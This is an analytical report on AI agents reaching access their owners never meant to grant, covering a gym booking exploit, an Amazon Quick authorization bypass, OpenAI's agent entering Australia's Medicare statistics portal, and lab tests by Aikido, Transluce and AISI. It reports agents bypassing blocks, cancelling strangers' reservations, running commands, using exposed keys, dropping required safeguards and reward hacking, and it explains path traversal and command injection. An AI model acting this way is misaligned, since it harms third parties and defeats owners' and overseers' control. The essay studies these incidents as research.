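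All of this rests on Bird's account and the messages he shared. Information Age reports that many people were sceptical, mainly because Bird's employer sells AI products. According to NDTV, the gym's software supplier told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so the supplier has not publicly confirmed the flaws. ASD attributes the facts to the ABC's report and mentions no investigation of its own.

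However, both flaws are ordinary, and TechRepublic reports that the security firm Aikido later saw the same model exploit both in a simulated gym system. That makes Bird's story credible, though it cannot confirm what happened on the real server.

### Amazon Quick's disabled chat agents

Amazon Quick is a business intelligence service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with AI chat agents that answer questions about an organisation's data. Administrators can use settings called custom permissions to switch features off for particular users or for everyone. AWS promotes these settings on its Business Intelligence Blog as a way to control access to all major capabilities, including chat agents.

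In early 2026 Jason Kao, founder of the security firm Fog Security, found that Amazon Quick enforced its block on chat agents only in the interface. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) describes his test. He set custom permissions to deny all chat agent features across a whole account, signed in as a user without administrator rights, and sent the chat agent a question directly through the server. The agent answered normally.

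*QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (jcow, 2026), Fog Security's own report, shows that a request to search for chat agents got a 401 under the same settings and login that let a chat request through. AWS had therefore enforced the administrator's block on the search operation but not on the chat operation. New login credentials made no difference, so the server was not simply using permissions from before the change.

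The chat operation had an interface-only rule and no function-level check. The administrator had barred the user from chatting with agents at all, but AWS enforced this only by removing menu items. According to the passages that jcow quotes, AWS told customers in its documentation that restricting the capability would "completely disable all chat agent functionality". An administrator who read this would have had more confidence in the block and less reason to test it.

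Administrators had no other good way to block access to Quick's chat agents. According to Help Net Security, AWS's general permission system, which governs most AWS services, could not restrict them. The only user role without chat access could do little more than view dashboards. AWS also created a default chat agent in every account on activation, so users could reach one even if their organisation had never built its own.

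Fog Security reported the flaw on 4 March 2026. AWS began releasing a fix on 11 March and finished the next day, after which the same request got a 401 and an error code denying access to the agent. AWS rated the severity as "none", did not notify customers and published no security advisory. Fog Security disputes the rating because administrators had relied on a control that did not work. AWS replied in May that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to do anything.

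The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. Kao saw no access to other customers' accounts. According to jcow's summary of AWS's documentation, the default agent can use only the data and actions that its user already has permission to use. A blocked user could therefore probably learn from the agent only what they could already look up elsewhere in Quick, which supports AWS's statement about data.

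But some organisations switch AI features off because of regulations or internal policy, regardless of what data the features can reach. Such an organisation may have wrongly told an auditor in February that its staff could not use chat agents. Fog Security has the stronger argument on that point, since these customers had a reason to know even if nobody took any data.

Until August 2026, every new AI capability in Amazon Quick was available to all users on release, and administrators could restrict it only afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) describes a setting that denies new capabilities to chosen users until an administrator allows them. This makes it easier for administrators to specify who may use a capability, but the server still has to enforce those permissions on every operation.

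In the gym case an agent sent the request, whereas here a person sent it and an agent answered. An employee's agent working in her logged-in session could have sent Kao's request with the same effect, despite the missing menu item. The case provides no evidence that an agent would do this unprompted, because Kao was deliberately testing the block.

The operation in the Quick case is also more powerful than the ones in the library. Waiving a fine is a single action, but a caller who reaches a chat agent can ask it to do anything its tools allow. Quick's default agent could search the web, read uploaded files, and use any dashboards, knowledge bases and actions its user had permission to use. An administrator who switched the agent off would have expected to stop all of this from happening through chat, but one operation without a check left it available.

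## Public functions that run with the server's own rights

Some operations are open to everyone. A government statistics site, for example, draws a chart for any visitor who picks a year and a region. Role and ownership checks would refuse nobody there, because visitors need no role and nobody owns the statistics. The risk comes from the account that the server uses to run the function. That account can usually open files and run programs that visitors cannot, and a visitor who finds a way to control what the function does can use those rights.

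### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of a caller who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the name in his paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story he described as nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler on its system. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it let the compiler write to files in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file, and it would write debugging information there.

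One customer supplied the name of the billing file. The operating system would have blocked the customer from writing to that file directly. But the request to open it came from the compiler, so the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which covered the whole directory. The compiler then wrote debugging information over the billing records.

It is hard to say which program made the mistake, because the operating system applied its rules correctly and the compiler wrote its output where the customer asked. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare gave it rights to keep the statistics, and the customer gave it rights to work on the customer's files. When the compiler requested to open a file, it had no way to indicate which rights it was using, and the operating system accepted either.

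Tymshare could have programmed the compiler to reject the billing file's name. That would have protected only one file, and developers would have needed a similar rule for every other sensitive file and in every other program that accepted file names. Hardy argued instead for a design based on capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and they could not pass one for the billing file unless they already had it.

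Most web APIs resemble Tymshare's system more than Hardy's alternative. A request names a file or record as text, and the right to open it comes from somewhere else, often the server's own account.

### A public report at the library

Suppose the library adds a page of lending statistics. Anyone can choose a year and one of two layouts, "table" or "chart", without logging in. The developers write the function roughly like this:

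```
makeReport(request):
    layout = readFile("layouts/" + request.layout)
    numbers = loansPerMonth(request.year)
    return fill(layout, numbers)
```

The page sends only the words "table" and "chart". An agent that composes its own request can send "../settings" instead, where the two dots mean the folder above. The server needs its settings file to start, so its account has the right to read it. The operating system opens the file, and the reply contains the library's settings, which may include the password to its database. The agent has done what Tymshare's customer did, with makeReport in place of the compiler.

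Security engineers call this path traversal. Command injection is more serious. If the developers had drawn the chart by inserting the caller's title into a command for a drawing program, a caller could write a title that ended that command and began another, and the server would run both. The caller could then do nearly anything the server's account could do, such as listing folders, reading source code or writing new files.

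None of the checks from the gym and Amazon Quick cases would help here. Everybody may use makeReport, and nobody owns the numbers. The function has to check the value it receives:

```
    if request.layout is not "table" or "chart": return 400
```

The gap between the intended set and the permitted set can be very large in such a case. The library's documentation would be complete and accurate in listing one harmless operation, but a caller with no account could use that operation to reach whatever the server's account can reach.

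Jack & Jill's tool for fetching job advertisements and Lilli's search function, which CodeWall's agent exploited, were confused deputies of this kind. An AI agent can also become a confused deputy, for example when hidden text on a web page causes it to use its owner's login for someone else's purposes. In the Medicare case, however, the agent was the caller and the server was the deputy.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

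Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Until September 2026 it also ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that generated reports on the use of Medicare items and on spending on medicines. Researchers and academics were its main users. The website held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process individual claims, according to Australian officials quoted in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

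In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's later statement, the model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI says it expected the model to answer such questions from published statistics, but the model struggled to find this figure.

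The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, places the entry between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

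OpenAI found the activity only later, while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email, Information Age reports.

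The email is the most specific public description of the technique. OpenAI wrote that one of its models, without logging in, got the server to "carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI said its review found no sign that the model had opened patients' records, seen personal details or credentials, deleted anything, or given itself lasting access.

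This closely fits the standard description of a confused deputy. A caller without an account presumably had no right to read the portal's program files, but the server did, and the reporting interface passed on the caller's instructions. The exact mechanism is still unknown. The model may have supplied a file name that the developers did not foresee, hidden a command in a field, or used a feature of the reporting software that accepts whole programs.

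The test file is also informative, because writing a small file and reading it back is a common way to check whether one can write to a server. Looking up a spending figure doesn't require this, but an agent that had run out of ordinary methods might try it to learn what else it could do.

OpenAI's email had reported no evidence of access to credentials, but in its late September statement OpenAI wrote that the model "ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files", according to the list of affected services that IT-Online reproduces. OpenAI may have found the credentials as its review continued, but it did not explain in the list what they were for or whether the model used them. A working password could have taken the model beyond the reporting server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese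 as saying that the available evidence indicated no broader compromise of the network. In both accounts, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to patient records, which is plausible for a portal that held only aggregate figures.

OpenAI's review also found that its models had obtained configuration data and job logs through the public crime map of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and downloaded apparently public statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* also reports that a model sent crafted queries to the fire history service of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service and inferred details of the database that the service was not meant to expose.

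Several departments and agencies, including Services Australia itself, carried out a rapid review that the government commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government published 18 recommendations but neither the findings nor the report. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. Albanese suggested the report was withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The published recommendations give the government's policy response but do not explain how the agent got in or what the server let it do.

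### Did the agent get past a block?

In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said that blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information, but neither man named the technique it used.

A day after the announcement, Martin (2026) questioned this account in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, published by the cyber security news site The Record. The article followed up a reconstruction posted on social media, using copies of the portal's page code in the Internet Archive. For more than a decade the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically.

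The portal sent every browser a script that chose between two addresses for requests. If the visitor was using the statistics project on the production system, the script chose the address ending in "guest", which required no credentials. The site's own code would therefore have sent a visitor asking for Medicare statistics to the open endpoint.

Martin also suggests explanations for two other details in the official accounts. The same script published file names and the server's internal folder structure, so the agent could have learned "internal file names" by reading it. Since at least 2018, the portal had saved a dated image in a temporary folder whenever somebody requested a chart, so an ordinary request could have made the server write a file.

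Several security company executives told SC Media that the incident looked like a basic misconfiguration. Most said this depended on the archive evidence holding up, and they spoke before OpenAI published its longer statement. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told The Record that it was unclear whether the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

The archive evidence explains the entry well and fits OpenAI's statement that the model needed no private account or password. The explanation is still somewhat uncertain, because the archived copy of the script dates from April 2025, 14 months before the agent's visit, and the agency could have changed the code since. The rule also covered only the production system, so it would not explain entry through a test or pre-production copy.

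It is a much less convincing explanation of what the agent did next. The assessments below are inferences from the archived script and OpenAI's two accounts, because nobody has published the requests.

| What OpenAI reported | Could the archived code explain it? |
|---|---|
| Entry without an account or password | Yes, if the code was still in use |
| A list of files | Partly, since the script contained file names and folder paths |
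| A small test file, created and read back | Probably not, since the known automatic files were chart images |
| Reading program files and settings | Only if OpenAI meant the public script itself |
| Running commands on the server | No |

OpenAI's security team probably did not exaggerate an ordinary download. The public script is itself a program file containing settings, but downloading it does not involve making a server carry out instructions. OpenAI also had a strong interest in calling the episode harmless browsing if the evidence allowed it. Instead, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

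The most likely account combines the two. The agent probably entered through a public endpoint, then sent it something that made the server do more than produce reports, which would make the server a confused deputy. This is an inference, but it is consistent with both OpenAI's email and the archived script.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that during ordinary data-retrieval tasks in May and June, agents it linked to OpenAI tried SQL injection, path traversal and command injection on other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The report makes command execution at the Medicare portal more plausible, but it cannot show which requests the agent sent there.

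It is less clear what Prime Minister Albanese meant by "blocks". If the guest endpoint signed everyone in, the agent did not need to get past a login. The server may have refused particular queries once the agent was in, which would fit Marles's version. Or Albanese may have been describing the agent's failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare earlier that morning. The public evidence does not strongly favour either explanation.

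The agent's activity logs would probably settle the matter, because they should contain each request and reply in order. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote, and the documents tabled in parliament in November were emails and text messages. Services Australia's server logs could confirm the sequence if the agency kept them for June, but it has not published them either. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in its September email, so some record evidently exists.

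### "The server answered, so access was allowed"

Much of the dispute turns on an argument that people make about open endpoints in general. It has three premises:

1. The server carried out the request.
2. A server carries out only what its code permits the caller to do.
3. Whatever the code permits, the owner permits.

If all three are true, the owner permitted the request.

The first premise is usually true of the request in question, but it can leave out earlier ones. If a server refuses a caller five times and accepts a sixth attempt by another route, the five refusals are also evidence of what the owner wants. An agent that followed the portal's own script to an open endpoint therefore has a better case than one that got there after several refusals, even if both received the same data.

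The second premise is true of simple operations, but it leaves out a step when the server is a confused deputy. Tymshare's operating system checked only the compiler's permission to write to the billing file, and the customer benefited from that permission. In the same way, when a server reads out its own settings, the system may have checked only whether the server's account could read the file, and not whether the caller should see it.

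The third premise is the important one, and there is a good case for it as a starting assumption because the web could hardly work without something like it. People do not ask a newspaper for permission before loading its front page, and search engines could not ask every site in advance. An owner who puts a publicly accessible server on the internet knows that strangers will send it requests. Since the owner can easily refuse them with a login or a single line of code, and callers cannot otherwise know what the owner wants, it would be unfair to blame callers for every wrong guess.

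These reasons show that an open endpoint is evidence of permission, but they do not prove that access is permitted. When a shop opens its front door, customers are invited in to look at the goods, but a customer who finds the stockroom unlocked too knows that the invitation does not extend to it. The unlocked stockroom is weak evidence that the shopkeeper decided to allow entry, because people often forget to lock doors.

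The same is true of code. In the library, cancelHold accepts a stranger's hold number because a developer left out a line, and nobody at the library decided that members could cancel each other's holds. Owners can be mistaken about what their own systems permit, so a missing check doesn't always count as consent. If it did, no capability a system permitted could be unintended.

This still leaves callers with a usable rule in many cases, because a public function usually has an obvious purpose. Someone who asks a reporting tool for a report is accepting the owner's offer, even if the owner regrets publishing some of the figures. Using the tool to read its source code falls outside that offer, and a caller can see this without knowing the owner's private thoughts.

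In the Medicare portal incident, the argument holds for entering and requesting statistics, because the site's own code directed visitors to the guest endpoint, which is a clear invitation to use it. If the agent also ran commands and read internal files, as OpenAI says it did, the argument fails for those actions, because the invitation covered only spending reports.

In some cases between the two, a caller uses a function in the ordinary way but to get records it should not see. The owner's purpose is then a less useful guide, and American courts have struggled with a case of this kind.

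### What American courts have decided

In 2010, AT&T ran a web page where iPad owners could log in to their mobile data accounts. To save them typing, the server filled in the customer's email address when a request contained the serial number of the iPad's SIM card. It did not check who sent the request. Daniel Spitler noticed this and wrote a program that tried one possible serial number after another, collecting about 114,000 email addresses. Andrew Auernheimer helped him and gave the list to a journalist.

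AT&T had left out an object-level check on a public function. Each request differed from a real customer's only in the number. Defenders of the two men made the argument above almost word for word, saying that AT&T had put the addresses on a public server and the server had supplied them to anyone who asked.

A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and he received a 41-month sentence. In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), a federal appeals court vacated the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey at the relevant time. The court remarked in a footnote that the trial had produced no evidence of the program breaching a password gate or other code-based barrier. That remark favours the defence but was not a ruling, so people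 who cite the case as proof that open data is free to take overstate what the court decided.

The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. He had a valid login but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he had not "exceeded authorized access" under the Act. The phrase covers people who obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, but not people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

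The majority compared the test to gates that are either up or down. This seems to help the argument from the server's answer, since an endpoint without a login looks like an open gate. But the Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies do too. It also spoke of areas within a computer, so the program files can be off limits to a person even if the reports are open to them.

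An older case fits the confused deputy better. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet partly through flaws in two widely used public services, one for delivering mail and one for looking up users. Both services were supposed to accept requests from strangers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he had found holes in the services that gave him a special route into the machines, and had not used the services for anything related to their intended function. Under that reasoning, a caller may request a report from a public reporting tool but is not authorised to run commands through it.

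None of this binds an Australian court. The three cases show that American law has not adopted the third premise as a general rule, although *Van Buren* made it more attractive for data that no barrier protects.

### What Australian law asks

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. A prosecutor has to prove that the access was unauthorised, that the data was restricted, and that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

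The Code treats authorisation and restriction as separate questions, which the argument about open endpoints conflates. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to cause it, and a server's reply does not create an entitlement. Data is "restricted" only if an access control system associated with a function of the computer restricts access to it. The absence of such a system is therefore not consent under this section, but it may still defeat the charge because the section covers only restricted data.

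The guest endpoint would probably rule out the offence for the Medicare portal's public reports, but the case is less clear for the program files. A prosecutor could argue that the server's file permissions and reporting interface together kept visitors away from those files. The defence could answer that a system that opened them for an anonymous visitor was not restricting anything. No court has considered these facts, and a judge would need the unpublished logs to do so.

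The mental elements may be a greater obstacle. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), cites the same offence as a relevant example but calls AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent is not a legal person and cannot hold intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when the agent acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The Code allows courts to attribute fault to a company through its managers or a corporate culture that tolerated the offence. But OpenAI says it learned of the access about two months afterwards, and a prosecutor would have to show what the company intended and knew in June.

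Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that when Albanese announced the incident, he said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary compiled partly by AI from other outlets' reports, says the police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but the government has released no such finding. In November, Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

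The rapid review recommended considering a new offence that would avoid much of the difficulty over intent. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted by Information Age. A court would examine the company's precautions, including whether it should have let an experimental model send live requests to other people's servers.

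## When agents use access nobody meant them to have

A missing check on a server does no harm until somebody sends a request it would have stopped. An agent has to find an unguarded operation before using it, but does not have to recognise that the operation exceeds what the owner meant to allow.

When the library member's agent transposes two digits and cancels a stranger's hold, it doesn't realise it has crossed a limit. Another agent might notice that cancelHold accepts any hold number and use it anyway, or notice and leave it alone. The stranger loses the hold in the first two cases, but only in the second does the agent act knowingly. Clearer instructions can help an agent that did not see a limit, but they may do little for one that saw it and carried on.

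There is fairly good evidence on how agents find unintended access. Agents in the experiments by Bechard and colleagues and by Peng looked for endpoints during ordinary office work. Whether an agent recognizes that the access is unintended is much harder to study, because researchers see only what it writes and sends. An agent that apologizes afterwards can classify the act as wrong once it sees the result, but it may not have done so before sending the request. Cases are more informative when the agent had read about the limit or the server had already refused it.

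### Aikido's simulated gym

Aikido, a security vendor, tested how often an agent would repeat what Bird's agent had done at his gym. It built a mock booking site with the two flaws Bird had described and a seven-day booking window. Its ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, running on OpenClaw version 2026.4.1, produced 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic.

The agent got around the booking window in nine conversations, in five of them after the first user message. In two conversations, it also cancelled another member's reservation. The members were fictional, and Aikido said that no prompt included a request to exploit a vulnerability.

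| Behaviour | Conversations | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed the booking window | 9 of 10 | about 56% to 100% |
| Cancelled another member's reservation | 2 of 10 | about 3% to 56% |

The intervals are wide because there were only ten conversations. An agent that cancels strangers' bookings in 3% of such conversations could do so in two out of ten by chance, and so could one that does it half the time. The intervals also assume that the ten conversations were randomly sampled from those people have with such agents, and they were not.

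The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) points out that all ten opening prompts directed the model to examine the site's API or backend, whereas Bird had only asked for a class. Aikido therefore did much of the work of finding the gap for the agent, and it published no comparison group with a plain booking request. The nine-in-ten figure estimates how often this model uses such a gap after a user tells it to look at the API. The rate could be far lower for users who only ask to book a class.

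Several prompts mentioned the seven-day restriction while asking for consistent bookings. Only one of the ten conversations stayed within the window, so the agent must have broken the limit in at least some of the conversations that mentioned it. The restriction was the gym's rule, and a member could not waive it, even if such a prompt could be read as a hint to get around it. The model may have read it that way.

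In the first run, the agent cancelled a confirmed booking, and the system automatically gave the place to the person at the top of the waiting list. The agent then wrote that "one real member did lose their spot" and that it should not have tested on a real reservation. It stopped without anyone telling it to. As in Bird's case, it expressed concern for the other member only after the cancellation.

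Aikido also sampled the model's choices at 16 points in the conversations. The most common choice at each point had an average probability of 96.38%. This suggests that the agent would usually make the same choice if it reached the same point again, and that the differences between runs came largely from how each conversation had developed. However, an average can hide a few points where the choice was close to even.

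The test covered one build of OpenClaw and one application. Aikido also ran the model without extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before acting, and its researchers said that more reasoning would probably increase refusals. Aikido benefits commercially when companies worry about flaws like these, which is a reason to want an independent repeat, but the shortage of comparison conditions is the more serious weakness.

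Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour before it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic described it as at times "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, meaning it took risky actions without first asking permission. Anthropic judged that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it had observed were serious enough to affect its release decision.

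According to The Hacker News, the same system card reports that Opus 4.6 wrongly refused only 0.04% of harmless requests in a difficult test set, compared with 8.50% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Together, the two findings do not establish that Anthropic trained away caution along with needless refusals, because a model could refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less likely to pause before a risky action.

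### Agents that were only fetching data

Aikido's agent worked in an invented gym, but researchers have also found traces of agents probing real websites during ordinary tasks. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of a free security service that visits web addresses for its users and reports what it finds. Agents had been asking the service to visit addresses so that they could get data from pages they could not reach directly.

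The work, published by Transluce, covers tens of thousands of such queries. In the earliest clear case, on 6 March 2026, an agent wanted statistics on drug enforcement in Thailand. When a direct request failed, it tried a tool that extracts text from web pages. When that failed too, it wrote a small program and put it inside a web address.

In May and June, agents probed three sites for security flaws: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the public data service Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents first tried to retrieve data in normal ways and began sending the probes when they got errors. Cable and colleagues found only a small number of probes and no evidence that any of them worked.

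Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the health institute's firewall blocked the agents' retrieval attempts and probes. The agents then fetched the file they wanted from the institute's pre-production server. The file was public, so no secrets were exposed, but the agents had bypassed controls that the institute used to keep automated visitors out.

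In terms of the four sets, the institute meant the public to have the file's contents, but fetching the file by program from a test server was presumably an unintended capability. The case is also better evidence about recognition than an apology is, because the firewall had refused the agents before they changed servers. The refusal was at least a signal that the owner did not want these requests, though it is unknown whether the agents interpreted it as a rule or as another technical fault.

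Cable and colleagues connect the activity at Data USA and the health institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but they do not make that direct link for the New Mexico case. The public records might also be missing successful attacks, because account holders at the scanning service can keep their scans private. On 14 June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with it.

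A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had also attacked a US Department of Education data site and Library and Archives Canada, without success. Agents had aggressively probed many other US government sites without trying to break in, sometimes violating written usage policies. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

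*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports similar findings from Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up that traced OpenAI agents to 55 websites between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected was public, but they also tried to create accounts and looked for exposed configuration files, which often contain addresses and passwords and so can provide access as well as data.

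Some agents also used access they had found. For example, OpenAI's models queried a Victorian health reporting system with an exposed access key. Owners normally issue such a key to a particular caller or program, so an agent that finds one and uses it has fairly clear grounds to suspect that the key was meant for someone else. However, some sites do publish keys for any visitor's browser to use.

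These investigations address the largest weakness in Aikido's experiment, because they involved mundane tasks on real websites. But the records include the agents that escalated without showing how many others hit an error and gave up, so nobody can use them to calculate how often agents turn to probing.

### Newer models in security tests

Aikido's result is about a model from February 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. Anthropic has run controlled simulations on some of them, including its own Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic (2026) presents these simulations as a search for substantial misalignment, so they can help show what agents might do under unusual pressure, but not how often agents would do it in normal use. The simulations also did not involve Aikido's gym.

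Counts for even newer models come from an accident. On 28 July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of hacking skill. It had run the test 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

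Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents tried, among other things, to insert malicious code into an open-source project and to create fake online identities to deceive people. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

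Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not told them to stay off the internet, and had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI told Axios that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", which is fair. Agents in a test of hacking skill are also supposed to look for weaknesses, so unlike a gym member's assistant, these agents were doing their job until they chose a target outside the exercise.

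Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to AISI's account as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. These counts don't show how much more likely one model is to misbehave than the other, because one run can contain several actions and a comparison would need the number of runs for each model. The runs do give some reason to doubt that the behaviour seen in Opus 4.6 has disappeared in newer models.

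### Why agents do it

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a page it reads, but none of the accounts above mentions such an attacker. The security firm Irregular argues in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* that an agent can decide on offensive actions, even against its own operator, without direction from a designer or an attacker. Four explanations for this kind of behaviour have some supporting evidence, and all four could be true at once.

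An agent that gets an error is still under pressure to finish its task, so it looks for another route. This fits Transluce's records, where probing came after ordinary retrieval had failed. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect by giving seven models tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a document before uploading it or checking access before querying a database. They made the safeguard's own service fail in some runs and introduced faults at random in others.

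After a fault, agents continued without the safeguard in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and 9 of 247 with random ones. Some of the difference arose because agents encountered the targeted faults more often. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. In a further experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard in 7 of 36 runs with one failure and 20 of 36 with three. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

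Pressure after failure cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents still worked without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs when Ma and colleagues introduced no faults. GPT-4.1 mini often skipped the protection from the start, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs. Several of the models were old or small by 2026 standards, and the safeguards were steps in the agent's own instructions, whereas the gym's limit was a rule of someone else's service. The experiment supports the idea that agents generally tend to put the goal before its conditions, but its percentages do not apply to undocumented endpoints.

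Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. If the task is to find a figure and the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, an agent that gets around a block to find it receives the same reward as one that finds it in a published table, and a larger reward than one that stops at the block and says so. Over many tasks, this makes the workaround more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way that the designers did not want.

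In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that reward hacking, which OpenAI says includes reaching for unintended tools to gain an edge, is common in training and evaluations. It also says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI tested for cheating did cheat.

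Transluce's records suggest that agents made simple lookups in November 2025, worked around access limits by March and probed for security flaws by May. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. They are less confident that the November requests came from the same agents. OpenAI may also have switched to more capable models or harder tasks during this period, either of which could produce a similar pattern.

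**Unclear limits.** An agent cannot respect a limit that nobody has mentioned and the server does not reveal. AISI's technical report lists unclear limits among five possible contributing factors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what was prohibited. Unclear limits could also partly explain Bird's case, since he asked about moving up a waiting list and set no conditions.

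The explanation works less well where the agent had the information. Some of Aikido's prompts mentioned the booking window, and the health institute's firewall had refused the agents. Ma and colleagues recorded 68 runs in which an agent received valid confirmation that a safeguard was not in place and still planned the unprotected operation. Telling an agent about a limit may well reduce violations, but some agents in these cases went past limits they had been told about.

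**Testing mistaken for permission.** Bird's agent first presented the cancellation as a test, writing "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" in the message quoted by Tom's Hardware. Aikido's agent also called its cancellation a test. Programmers often test things, but usually on copies of a system where mistakes do no harm. On a live system, a cancellation sent as a test has the same effect as any other. An agent that has learned from programmers' habits may assume an action is harmless because it is called a test.

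In security evaluations, an agent can also mistake a real system for a test target. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise run by Irregular, in which the target's invented name happened to match a real domain. The environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not, and the model mistook the real website for part of the exercise and exploited it. The mistake was reasonable given what the model had been told. It cannot explain the cases at the gym or the health institute, where nobody had set up an exercise.

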